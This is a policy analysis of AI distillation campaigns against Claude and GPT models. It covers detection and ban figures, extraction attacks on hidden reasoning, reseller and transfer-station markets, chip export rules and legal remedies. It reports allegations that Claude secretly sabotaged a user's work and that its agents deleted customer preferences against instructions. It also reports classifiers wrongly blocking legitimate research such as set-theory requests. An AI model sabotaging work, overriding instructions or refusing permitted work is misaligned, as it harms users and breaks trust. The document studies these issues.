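Anthropic also says it banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that it often banned them within two hours of a campaign starting, while KultureGeek says only that it sometimes took less than two hours. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, a copier could collect about 250,000 exchanges in two hours, more than the total Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in its February report. A ban within two hours is therefore most effective when the copier can't quickly open new accounts. The two-hour figure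 also can't include campaigns that Anthropic never noticed.

Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new defences. This gap matters because the companies it accuses have money, skilled researchers and a strong reason to keep trying. Anthropic describes its safety system as "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons", but outsiders can't verify this comparison.

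### How many honest requests get blocked

Anthropic says its classifier's false-positive rate, which normally means the share of harmless requests wrongly blocked, is below 0.1 percent. Even at a rate of 0.1 percent, a classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones when nearly all requests are harmless.

Suppose a developer receives 100 million requests, 10,000 of which are extraction attempts, and its classifier blocks every attempt but also 0.1 percent of harmless requests. At these hypothetical volumes, it would wrongly block 99,990 requests, about ten for every attempt it caught. A blocked request would have only a 9 percent chance of being a real attempt.

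The ratio depends on how common extraction is. If a million of the 100 million requests were extraction attempts, the classifier would catch them all and wrongly block 99,000 other requests, so about ten in eleven blocks would be correct. Anthropic hasn't published its total traffic, but if most of Alibaba's 3 million exchanges on its busiest day counted as attempts, Anthropic would have needed about 30 billion requests that day for extraction to be as rare as in the first example.

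The published rate may not be per request, because The Straits Times quotes it without saying what it is a share of. Anthropic could mean that fewer than 0.1 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless, which would be about ten wrong blocks in the first example instead of 99,990. It could also be counting accounts or conversations. Anthropic could clarify this in one sentence, and the answer matters more now that customers may have to pay for blocked requests.

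Even if the rate is per request, 0.1 percent is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. The errors also won't be spread evenly. At 0.1 percent, a programmer whose software sends 1,000 requests a day would be wrongly blocked once a day on average. Someone asking for recipes will probably never be blocked, while a mathematician who wants every step of a proof may be blocked often.

### What the defences cost honest developers

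Tim Sweeney, chief executive of the games company Epic Games, seems to have been blocked by mistake. According to *CEO Epic Games nổi giận vì Claude chặn nhầm yêu cầu*, a news report from the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, he complained that Claude had refused to help with his mathematical research in set theory because the system mistook it for distillation. He said he used a company account for only one or two hours a day. If so, the content of his requests probably triggered the block, rather than their volume. Sweeney later made clear that he was criticising the anti-distillation feature and still thought highly of Anthropic's best models.

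These restrictions can also affect AI researchers whose work resembles copying. iXBT's *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения* (2026) reports a complaint from a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who said he used an open model to generate training examples and Claude only to run the process and analyse the results. He said Anthropic then moved him from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, ended his sessions and blocked work on fine-tuning.

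The article describes only one student's experience, and Anthropic hadn't commented, so it is weaker evidence of mass blocking than its headline suggests. Hong Kong is also an unsupported region, so if he was using Claude there, he wasn't entitled to it. But researchers in supported countries do similar work, and it is hard to tell whether a university project that fine-tunes an open model counts as training a competing model, which Anthropic's terms forbid.

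Other developers have had to change working software. Programs that run long tasks often summarise the earlier part of a conversation to save space, add reminders partway through, or change the model's tools. Anthropic says all of these may now cause errors. It offers replacements for some of them, several still in beta, and tells customers to check whether their cloud platform supports each one. In the meantime, customers can have the API drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens they pay for. It adds that keeping conversations unchanged lets the API reuse earlier work more often, which may lower some customers' bills.

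Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that customers may be charged for legitimate requests that receive no answer. The sums are probably small for most customers, but a company confident that its error rate is low could afford to refund them.

Silently altered answers may be a more serious problem, because customers can't see the changes. In late November, users accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their work, and Anthropic denied it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026). Astropulse, a pixel artist who builds image models, said a model Claude had helped build still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored his instructions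 and built something other than what it described.

That is weak evidence of sabotage, because it compares only one attempt with each assistant and Claude may have done the job badly. The other prominent accusation came from Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, who said Claude had removed members' skin-tone preferences from his company's software. In his logs, Claude's agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait". That looks more like a misplaced anti-discrimination rule than a defence against copying, though deleting the preferences against instructions would still be a serious fault.

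The accusations are hard to disprove, however, partly because Anthropic has said it is working on ways to make its outputs less useful to copiers. A customer who gets a bad answer can't tell an ordinary mistake from a countermeasure. Anthropic could reduce the suspicion by promising to tell customers whenever it blocks or downgrades a request, but that would alert copiers too.

### OpenAI's fixes and the reported move to Astra

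After the July 2026 campaign, OpenAI strengthened its defences. It now combines adversarial testing, model training, classifiers and API restrictions with investigations of coordinated campaigns. It says its updated safeguards for reasoning resemble those it uses for biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI tested these safeguards by having adaptive automated attackers try to recover the reasoning a model had generated for an earlier prompt. The attackers succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. Both the model and its safeguards changed between the tests, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop. Like Anthropic's figures, these come from the company itself. But OpenAI launched the attacks, so it knew how many there were without having to detect them.

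The 54 percent figure is also embarrassing for OpenAI. Astra came out in September, more than a month after the company had shut down a campaign to extract hidden reasoning, yet attackers in OpenAI's own test could still recover that reasoning more than half the time.

In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train V4.1-Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to a Reuters summary relayed by NDTV (*DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*). IBTimes UK says that, according to sources cited in the reporting, Anthropic's new restrictions had pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI, whose API had looser defences.

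The report relies on unnamed people said to have direct knowledge. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, and nobody has published account records or other technical evidence. DeepSeek released its model on 17 October, about six weeks after OpenAI began rolling out Astra, so it could have used Astra's outputs late in training but probably not throughout.

The reason copiers moved to Astra is less certain than the move itself. They may have wanted it because it was new and powerful. MiniMax had switched much of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day, before Anthropic had any such restrictions to escape. OpenAI's test result supports the claim that Astra was a relatively easy target, but it doesn't show that anyone exploited the weakness.

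If the report is right, Anthropic's defences helped the industry less than its figures suggest. A fall of 90 percent or more in extraction from Claude would be a success for Anthropic, but copiers who collected the same amount from Astra instead would have lost little. Their move to Astra would also be some evidence that the fall was real, since they would have had less reason to leave if they were still getting what they wanted from Claude.

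### Sharing what they find

Developers can warn one another about copiers, making it harder for them to move from one developer's models to another's. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about copying through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times. OpenAI confirmed this, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Anthropic had written in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

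Developers can share information about copying campaigns, as cybersecurity companies have long done with attacks. A developer that finds a campaign can pass on details such as its network addresses or prompt template, and other developers can then search their own traffic for them. A small cluster of odd accounts at one company may look much more suspicious once a second company has seen the same addresses.

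The companies don't know how much antitrust rules let them share, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat*. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to reduce that uncertainty. The companies have other reasons to hold back full logs, which contain customers' private data, and detailed descriptions of classifiers, which could help a rival or leak to copiers. Indicators also go out of date quickly, because copiers can change addresses and rewrite templates.

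There is little public evidence of how well sharing works. No member appears to have said how many campaigns it found through another member's warning. If The Information's report is right, DeepSeek and Moonshot moved to Astra about five months after the sharing became public, even though Anthropic had named both companies in February.

Sharing warnings can also spread mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly links an honest company to a campaign and OpenAI acts on the warning without checking it, the company might lose its OpenAI account as well. The Forum's members could limit this by investigating warnings before acting on them, but they don't appear to have published any rules about it.

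## Resellers, cloud platforms and checks on computing customers

Developers can warn each other only about activity they can see, and many requests reach their models through another company. CNAS divides the evidence about a customer into four kinds: what the customer requests, who holds the account, where the connection comes from, and how the account is used over time. A developer that sells directly has nearly all of this evidence, but one whose model is sold through a cloud platform or reseller may have very little.

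### Who sees what on each route

| Route | Who knows the customer | Who sees the requests | Whose rules apply | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer's | The developer |
| Cloud platform | The platform | The platform, and often not the developer | The platform's, plus any the developer adds by contract | The platform; the developer mostly has to ask the platform |
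| Authorised aggregator | The aggregator | The aggregator and whoever runs the model | The aggregator's and those of whoever runs the model | The aggregator, for one customer; whoever runs the model, for the aggregator as a whole |
| Transfer station | The station, if anyone | The station and whoever runs the model | The developer's terms, which forbid the sale | The station; the developer or platform can close the accounts it uses |

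An aggregator, such as OpenRouter or Eden AI, openly sells access to many developers' models through one connection, so a software firm can switch models without rewriting its program. "Authorised" describes aggregators only loosely. CNAS says they have no formal relationship with developers, while *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the legitimate ones as buying under transparent enterprise agreements.

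An aggregator can send requests under its own credentials, which makes a Chinese company's request look like any other customer's. The aggregator holds the record that would identify the company but has no duty to share it. It may also split one customer's requests among several hosts, and then no host sees the whole pattern. OpenRouter lets customers limit themselves to models whose owners permit distillation. This setting helps careful researchers, but copiers can leave it off. Some companies run aggregator software on their own machines, and then no outside company has a record.

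The last column of the table also makes cutting off access look more effective than it is. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese developers' systems switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

### What cloud platforms enforce

Anthropic applies its country and ownership rules to Claude customers on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the platforms hold most of the evidence needed to enforce them. Requests to Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, go to Amazon. CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share Bedrock customers' inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it hosts. A hospital has good reason to want that promise, but it may also keep Anthropic from comparing a suspicious Bedrock account with accounts on its own API. Anthropic said in February that the account networks it had found spread their requests across both.

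Some of Anthropic's controls still work when customers use its models through cloud platforms. Its check on edited conversations runs automatically there, and the company reviews cybersecurity customers itself. Linking accounts is harder because someone has to see the evidence from several services at once.

Platforms also have less reason than developers to look for copying. It mainly hurts Anthropic, while the platform earns money from the copier's requests and can later host the copier's open-weight model. Platforms do have some interest in stopping it, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. But CNAS says that their contracts with developers can leave it unclear who is responsible for stopping a campaign, and that a platform's security, safety and sales teams may each hold only part of the evidence.

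Google's terms require Claude customers on Vertex AI to follow Anthropic's country limits, but Google restricts access to its own Gemini models less on Vertex AI than on its developer API. One reason may be that Vertex customers have a Google Cloud account with a billing history.

Microsoft's treatment of China differed most sharply from OpenAI's. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure under its own contracts. When OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, Microsoft said its own offer there hadn't changed and that eligible customers could still use OpenAI models running in data centres outside the country. That October it reportedly stopped serving individuals in China but kept its business customers. It is unclear how many customers Microsoft had there, or whether it still sells on the same terms.

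Microsoft's sales weaken the national-security case for OpenAI's block, because a Shanghai company with an Azure contract is subject to the same Chinese security laws as one with an OpenAI account. The sales are also further evidence that American law didn't require the block. But Microsoft at least knew which companies it was selling to, while OpenAI's Chinese customers had often been using accounts registered abroad.

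It is unclear how Amazon, Google or Microsoft checks who owns a Claude customer, or whether any of them looks beyond the company that signs the contract. Staff at ByteDance and Ant could reportedly still use Claude through Azure, among other routes, in July 2026. If that is right, either Microsoft missed a Chinese parent company or the staff were using accounts in other names.

A platform's customer records can also be accurate without showing who is using an account. CNAS describes a lawsuit that Microsoft brought in December 2024 against the operators of a service that resold access to OpenAI's models using stolen Azure credentials. Microsoft's records for those accounts would have named the customers whose credentials were stolen.

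### The transfer-station market

A transfer station takes a customer's requests, forwards them through accounts it controls, and returns the answers. Customers in China can pay in yuan and don't need a foreign bank card or an account with the model's developer.

Regional blocks created much of the demand, but price matters too. Qian reports that stations commonly charge about one yuan (roughly 14 cents) for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic. They can do this partly by using free or discounted credit and by sharing one flat-rate subscription among several people. Some accounts come from stolen cards, though Qian says it is hard to verify how many. The American agencies say that Chinese AI developers also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among staff, so the agencies advise American companies to compare what subscribers pay with how much they use.

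If regional blocks and low prices both sustain the market, removing only one of them wouldn't end it. A developer that opened its API to China at the official price would still charge about seven times as much as the stations. Closing the subscription loophole would raise the stations' prices, but people who can't buy legally would still have a reason to use them.

No public estimate covers the whole market, but several counts suggest it is large:

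- CNAS reports that the leading reseller of Claude on Chinese shopping platforms has made more than 50,000 transactions.
- Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, of which 116 had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals.
- The same team started from papers at two leading 2024 conferences and found 92 projects with public code that called a language model through an API. Of these, 21 used at least one unauthorised service.

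Researchers who publish their code are an unusual group, so the share of about 23 percent is weak evidence about companies or hobbyists, but it does show that many of the customers aren't copying models. Zhang and colleagues don't treat using these services as misconduct in itself, since many of the researchers who use them work where they can't buy access officially.

The sellers are mostly small and hard to identify. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, only one service had a valid Chinese corporate registration, and four had closed by the time the team finished its paper. Eleven ran on the same family of open-source software. CNAS scanned the internet for that software and found it unusually concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, which suggests that many stations route their traffic through servers there.

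Some operators are larger. CNAS describes CloseAI, which advertises itself as Asia's largest enterprise platform of this kind and claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. CloseAI lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses, so bans cost it money, but not enough to put it out of business.

Qian argues that every control the developers have added, from phone numbers to live selfies, has created a business that sells a way around it. Some of these businesses recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks for somebody else, and criminals could later reuse their faces for fraud. Low prices support Qian's argument. If identity checks had made accounts scarce, access through a station should cost more than the official price. It usually costs far less, although this could also be because the station is supplying a cheaper model.

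Customers also risk exposing their data, because a station can in principle read every request and answer. CNAS cites a finding by the House select committee on China that CloseAI and another large operator send traffic over networks run by the state-linked carriers China Telecom and China Unicom. Chinese developers say that some stations sell their customers' conversations as training data. Qian couldn't verify this, but notes that anyone can download collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin.

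### When buyers get a different model

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services between September and December 2025, though Qian's article says they audited all 17. They bought access to eight GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models from each service and compared each of the 24 combinations of seller and model with the developer's official version. One test, called LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

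In 11 of the 24 cases (46 percent), the answers best matched a model other than the one advertised. The evidence of fraud is weaker than that total suggests, because only six of the 11 matched a clearly cheaper or weaker model. One seller's GPT-4o-mini, for example, resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Four others matched a larger or newer model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would normally cost the seller more, and one matched an earlier version of the same DeepSeek model. The six cases with a cheaper or weaker model are 25 percent of the 24, the same share the *KBF* study found with a different test.

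Two of those six are also uncertain. The GPT-5 from two sellers best matched GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small should do much worse. A second statistical test found that their answers differed from the official ones, so the sellers may have been serving another strong model or running GPT-5 with different settings.

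The matching method was fairly reliable in a trial where the team knew which model was answering. It wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest services and missed 5 percent of substitutions. The trial covered only three advertised models, so error rates could be higher for pairs of closely related models.

The largest drop in quality was in a model that passed the identity test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent on medical exam questions through Google and about 37 percent through each of the three sellers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The sellers' scores were so similar that they may have had a common cause, such as a default setting in software that many of these services share. In that case, the sellers may have been careless rather than deceitful.

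The team found no relationship between a seller's price and how far accuracy fell, though 24 cases are too few to rule out a modest one. Some of the sellers charged the official price or more, unlike the cheap stations Qian describes.

Substitution is a problem for research, because a paper may report the weaknesses of GPT-5 when another model gave the answers. It is also a problem for copiers, because a company that pays a station for Claude's answers could unknowingly train its own model on the output of a cheap Chinese model. The American agencies say that copiers run sophisticated quality checks to detect developers' countermeasures, and these checks would probably also catch crude substitution.

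### Checks on people who rent computing power

Companies that rent out chips can also check who is using large amounts of computing power, whatever model the customer runs or trains. American officials have tried two approaches.

On 29 January 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, proposed rules for American providers of "infrastructure as a service", which rent out processors, storage and networks. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately own those customers. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, providers would also have to tell the government when foreigners used their services to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

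Privacy advocates objected to the proposal. The Center for Democracy and Technology's statement, *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, points out that providers would have to demand documents from Americans too, to establish which customers were American. They would also have to keep each foreign customer's payment details, phone number and network addresses, with the time of every visit, for a long period.

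The Commerce Department appears not to have finalized the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a March 2025 copy of the text. No final version has been found since. The proposal was based on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked one of them, Order 14110, in January 2025.

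The second approach took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It regulates the chips rather than the cloud service. American controls already restricted shipping advanced chips to Chinese companies, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that those companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere, including in Southeast Asia. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop them from using such rentals to get around existing restrictions.

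Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a company based in China, or in another listed arms-embargoed country, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to one data centre or several that work as a unit. It covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in a listed country, and chips installed before the rule existed.

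Suppliers enforce the rule by asking foreign data centres about their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects suppliers to keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. API developers have no such presumption to rely on.

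| | Developer's check | January 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The developer, by its own choice | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres |
| Whom they check | API customers | Foreign customers and their owners | Data-centre customers, for links to listed countries |
| What triggers it | Depends on the model, the feature and signs of abuse | Being a foreign customer | More than about 750 H100-class chips |
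| Status | In force by contract | Apparently still only a proposal | In force |

The 2026 rule has an uncertain legal basis. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, and that the bill hasn't become law. A company that is refused a licence might therefore challenge the rule in court.

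The rule covers exports and foreign transfers of hardware, so it doesn't seem to apply when a Chinese company rents chips located in the United States. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify that customer.

### One firm, two sets of records

Suppose an AI company in Shenzhen has a subsidiary in Singapore that rents 1,000 H100 chips in a Malaysian data centre. The company also buys five million of Claude's answers through transfer stations, which collect them using 2,000 accounts, and then uses the rented chips to train its own model on those answers.

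The data centre's operator knows the subsidiary's name, how many chips it uses and when, what it pays, and how much data goes in and out. If the operator asked the right questions, it also knows about the parent company. The rental now needs a licence because it is over the limit. But the operator doesn't normally see what its customers store, and it has no reason to know that the training data came from Claude.

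Anthropic has the five million requests and answers, the payment details of the 2,000 accounts, and the network addresses they used, but the names on the accounts belong to strangers. Anthropic may recognise a copying campaign from the wording of the requests, but it can't see who bought the answers or what the buyer did with them.

The two sets of records have no name in common, so combining them wouldn't immediately identify the company. The timing might help, but if the campaign ended in early March and the rented chips became busy a week later, the subsidiary would be only a weak suspect. If 200 customers in the region rent that many chips, and one in ten starts a large training run in any given fortnight, about 20 of them would fit equally well.

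A shared network address would be much stronger evidence. If the subsidiary's rented machines had contacted the same server that sent requests to Anthropic, the server's address would appear in both Anthropic's and the data centre's records. The match would show that the subsidiary used the station, but not which answers it bought, because the station might have thousands of other customers. The station's sales records would show which ones, but neither Anthropic nor the data centre has them. If the company had bought the answers from a data vendor, there might be no matching address.

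Joining the records would therefore give investigators a short list of suspects, which is more than either side has alone, but several obstacles make this difficult.

The Stored Communications Act limits what American providers can disclose about their customers. CDT argued that the 2024 proposal would have made providers hand over subscriber details that the act lets the government obtain only with a subpoena or other legal process. CNAS points to an exception that lets a provider disclose records to protect its own "rights or property", but says it is unsettled how far this covers sharing across the industry. The exception seems to fit Anthropic better than a chip provider, since the copied answers aren't the chip provider's property. A Malaysian data centre may fall outside the act, but it will still have to consider local privacy law and the confidentiality terms in its contracts.

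The data centre also has little to gain from reporting a customer that is paying for 1,000 chips, since doing so would protect a company with which it has no relationship. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may now need information about their customers' customers and how they use the capacity, which existing contracts may not entitle data centres to obtain. The rule gives data centres a reason to ask who a customer is and how much computing it gets, but not where its training data came from.

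Amazon, Google and Microsoft are best placed to join the records, because they rent out chips and also sell access to models. If the Shenzhen company had bought Claude's answers and rented its chips from the same platform, that platform would hold both records, though its privacy promises and internal divisions might still keep it from comparing them. A company that buys answers through a transfer station avoids leaving both records with one platform, whatever its reason for using the station.

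The chip rule might also miss this kind of training. Five million answers would contain 50 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each, which is near the low end of Nathan Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through the data would take about 10²² operations for a model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At a third of that speed, one chip would finish in about 340 days, and 100 chips would finish in less than four days.

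A company could therefore fine-tune a large model on the copied answers with far fewer than 750 chips. Training the original model takes much more computing power. Reinforcement learning can too, because the model attempts each problem many times. The limit is more likely to affect those stages than the copying.

### How the two kinds of check interact

The two checks overlap most in tracing ownership. Anthropic and the Malaysian data centre both need to discover that the Singapore subsidiary has a parent in Shenzhen, and a cloud platform that rents chips and hosts Claude could do this once for both purposes. It couldn't simply reuse the answer, though, because the two rules apply different tests. Most of the law firms that have summarised the chip rule say it depends on where the ultimate parent is based, while Anthropic's rule depends on majority ownership and control. Jones Day's *United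 States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the chip rule more broadly, as covering companies that individuals in the listed countries own or control.

The country lists differ too. OpenAI supports Myanmar, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists it, as Burma, among the destinations the chip rule restricts. A company based there could use OpenAI's API, but its data centre would need a licence before the company could rent 1,000 advanced chips.

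Each check also covers cases that the other can't. If a company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented chips, the chip provider can see that customer, but the model's developer can do nothing about it. A chip provider can't stop a Chinese developer from training on its own chips at home, though Anthropic can still try to stop that developer from collecting Claude's answers. Katten says the chip rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies in restricted countries, so a Singaporean middleman with no Chinese owner could still trigger it. Developers also forbid such arrangements, but they rely mostly on the middleman to say who its customers are.

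A data centre's rental record is harder to fake than a developer's account record. Someone copying a model can replace a closed account within hours, but renting 1,000 chips requires a contract, a large payment and a particular building. The data centre is therefore more likely than the developer to know the company's real name.

The checks can also work against each other. CNAS notes that a copier uses American computers to generate its training data, which saves its own limited computing power for other work. The harder it is for a Chinese developer to rent chips, the more that computing power is worth, and the more the developer should be willing to pay for copied answers. Anthropic argues for an opposite effect, that a company with fewer chips can't make as much use of what it copies. Both effects are plausible, but the estimate above suggests that only a severe shortage of chips would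 prevent fine-tuning.

A drawback of strict checks on API customers is that some of the customers they exclude go to transfer stations, where neither the developer nor a cloud platform can identify them. Microsoft's sales to businesses in China gave Chinese companies access to a frontier model, but under contract and with customers Microsoft could investigate or cut off. Refusal is probably still the better policy for an AI developer that intends to copy the model, since identifying the developer doesn't recover the answers it has already collected. It's much less clear that refusing a retailer or a university laboratory, which would otherwise buy from a transfer station, makes anyone safer.

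## Government action and legal remedies

A developer has to go to court or persuade the government to act if it wants to recover the answers a copier has already collected or make someone pay for them, because closing the copier's account does neither.

### Suing a copier

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have sued any of the Chinese companies it accuses of copying. They could bring four main claims under American law, each with a serious weakness.

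The most obvious claim is breach of contract, because customers accept terms that forbid training competing models. The developer would first have to prove that the defendant accepted those terms. Evidence that justifies closing 20,000 accounts may not persuade a judge that one company was behind them all, and a company that bought its answers from a transfer station may never have agreed to anything. American courts have sometimes refused to let a company use its terms to control the copying of material it doesn't own. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, which collects data from websites, partly for this reason. AI developers usually let customers own the answers, so a company that copied them could make the same argument. A developer that won would still struggle to collect damages from a company with its assets in China.

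The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue, and prosecutors charge, people who access a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, holding in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are allowed to access information don't break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a genuine account who trains a model on the answers has therefore probably broken only a contract. Using stolen API keys is a much clearer case of unauthorised access, and accounts opened under false names fall somewhere in between. Microsoft sued over stolen keys in December 2024. CNAS reports that the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, and that people used the service to make non-consensual deepfake images, so the suit wasn't about distillation.

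Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain that information. The main obstacle to a developer's claim is that developers sell their models' answers to the public. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls it a "novel question" whether systematically collected answers can be trade secrets. A developer could cite a 2020 federal appeals court ruling that copying enough publicly available insurance quotes might amount to taking the secret database behind them. Hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate for protection because developers encrypt it. The closest case is probably from 2025, when the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused a rival of using someone else's credentials to access its product and trick the model into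 revealing its hidden instructions.

Copyright is the developer's weakest claim. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, so many of a model's answers may not be copyrighted. When an answer is copyrighted, the developer has usually assigned the rights to the customer.

The law is thus better at punishing people for how they got access to a model than for what they did with its answers. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its owner's terms. Prosecutors can already charge wire fraud when copiers use false credentials, but they are unlikely to gain custody of defendants who stay in China.

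### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memorandum on adversarial distillation, known as NSTM-4. He blamed "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities, mainly based in China, that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) quotes the four things Kratsios committed the administration to do:

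- Share information with American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, including who is involved and how they work.
- Help companies coordinate better with each other.
- Develop best practices with industry for detecting and stopping the campaigns.
- "Explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

The memorandum places no duties on companies, such as requiring developers to check their customers or cloud platforms to report theirs. It also lets agencies "explore" measures without adopting any. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo from a Washington think tank, calls for specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to chips.

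The government has acted on some of it. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent Beijing a formal message. In June another memorandum directed the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies on protecting models from theft and copying, according to Government Executive (2026). The joint advisory in September published some of the government's information.

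### Whether answering a request is an export

Under the Commerce Department's published guidance, serving a model to a foreign customer is generally not an export, because the model stays on the developer's computers and the customer receives only answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this view of remotely used software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website when the firm wrote.

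On 12 June 2026 the department took the opposite position and treated API access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a controlled release. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. That rule is an odd basis for a worldwide order because it applies to specific countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreign person, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown considers this use of the two powers unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) also notes the order's breadth, since such letters usually concern specific buyers.

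Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

The published position and the June letter are hard to reconcile. A developer can probably serve a foreign customer today without an export licence, as long as the customer isn't under sanctions and the model's answers don't contain controlled technical information. But the department has shown it is willing to require a licence overnight by private letter, and a developer that receives such a letter will probably comply before disputing it, as Anthropic did.

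### Listings and sanctions

The government has two main ways to punish the accused companies. It can put them on the Commerce Department's Entity List, or it can use the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to freeze their assets and ban Americans from dealing with them.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that listings and sanctions would both be "on the table" for covert copying that amounts to theft. The US government had used neither over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). When Reuters asked about distillation on 17 November, the Commerce Department referred it to earlier statements such as Bessent's, The Straits Times reports. No listing or sanction over distillation has come to light since.

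The evidence requirement isn't the obstacle to listing a company, because the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. According to Just Security, the public record already meets this standard.

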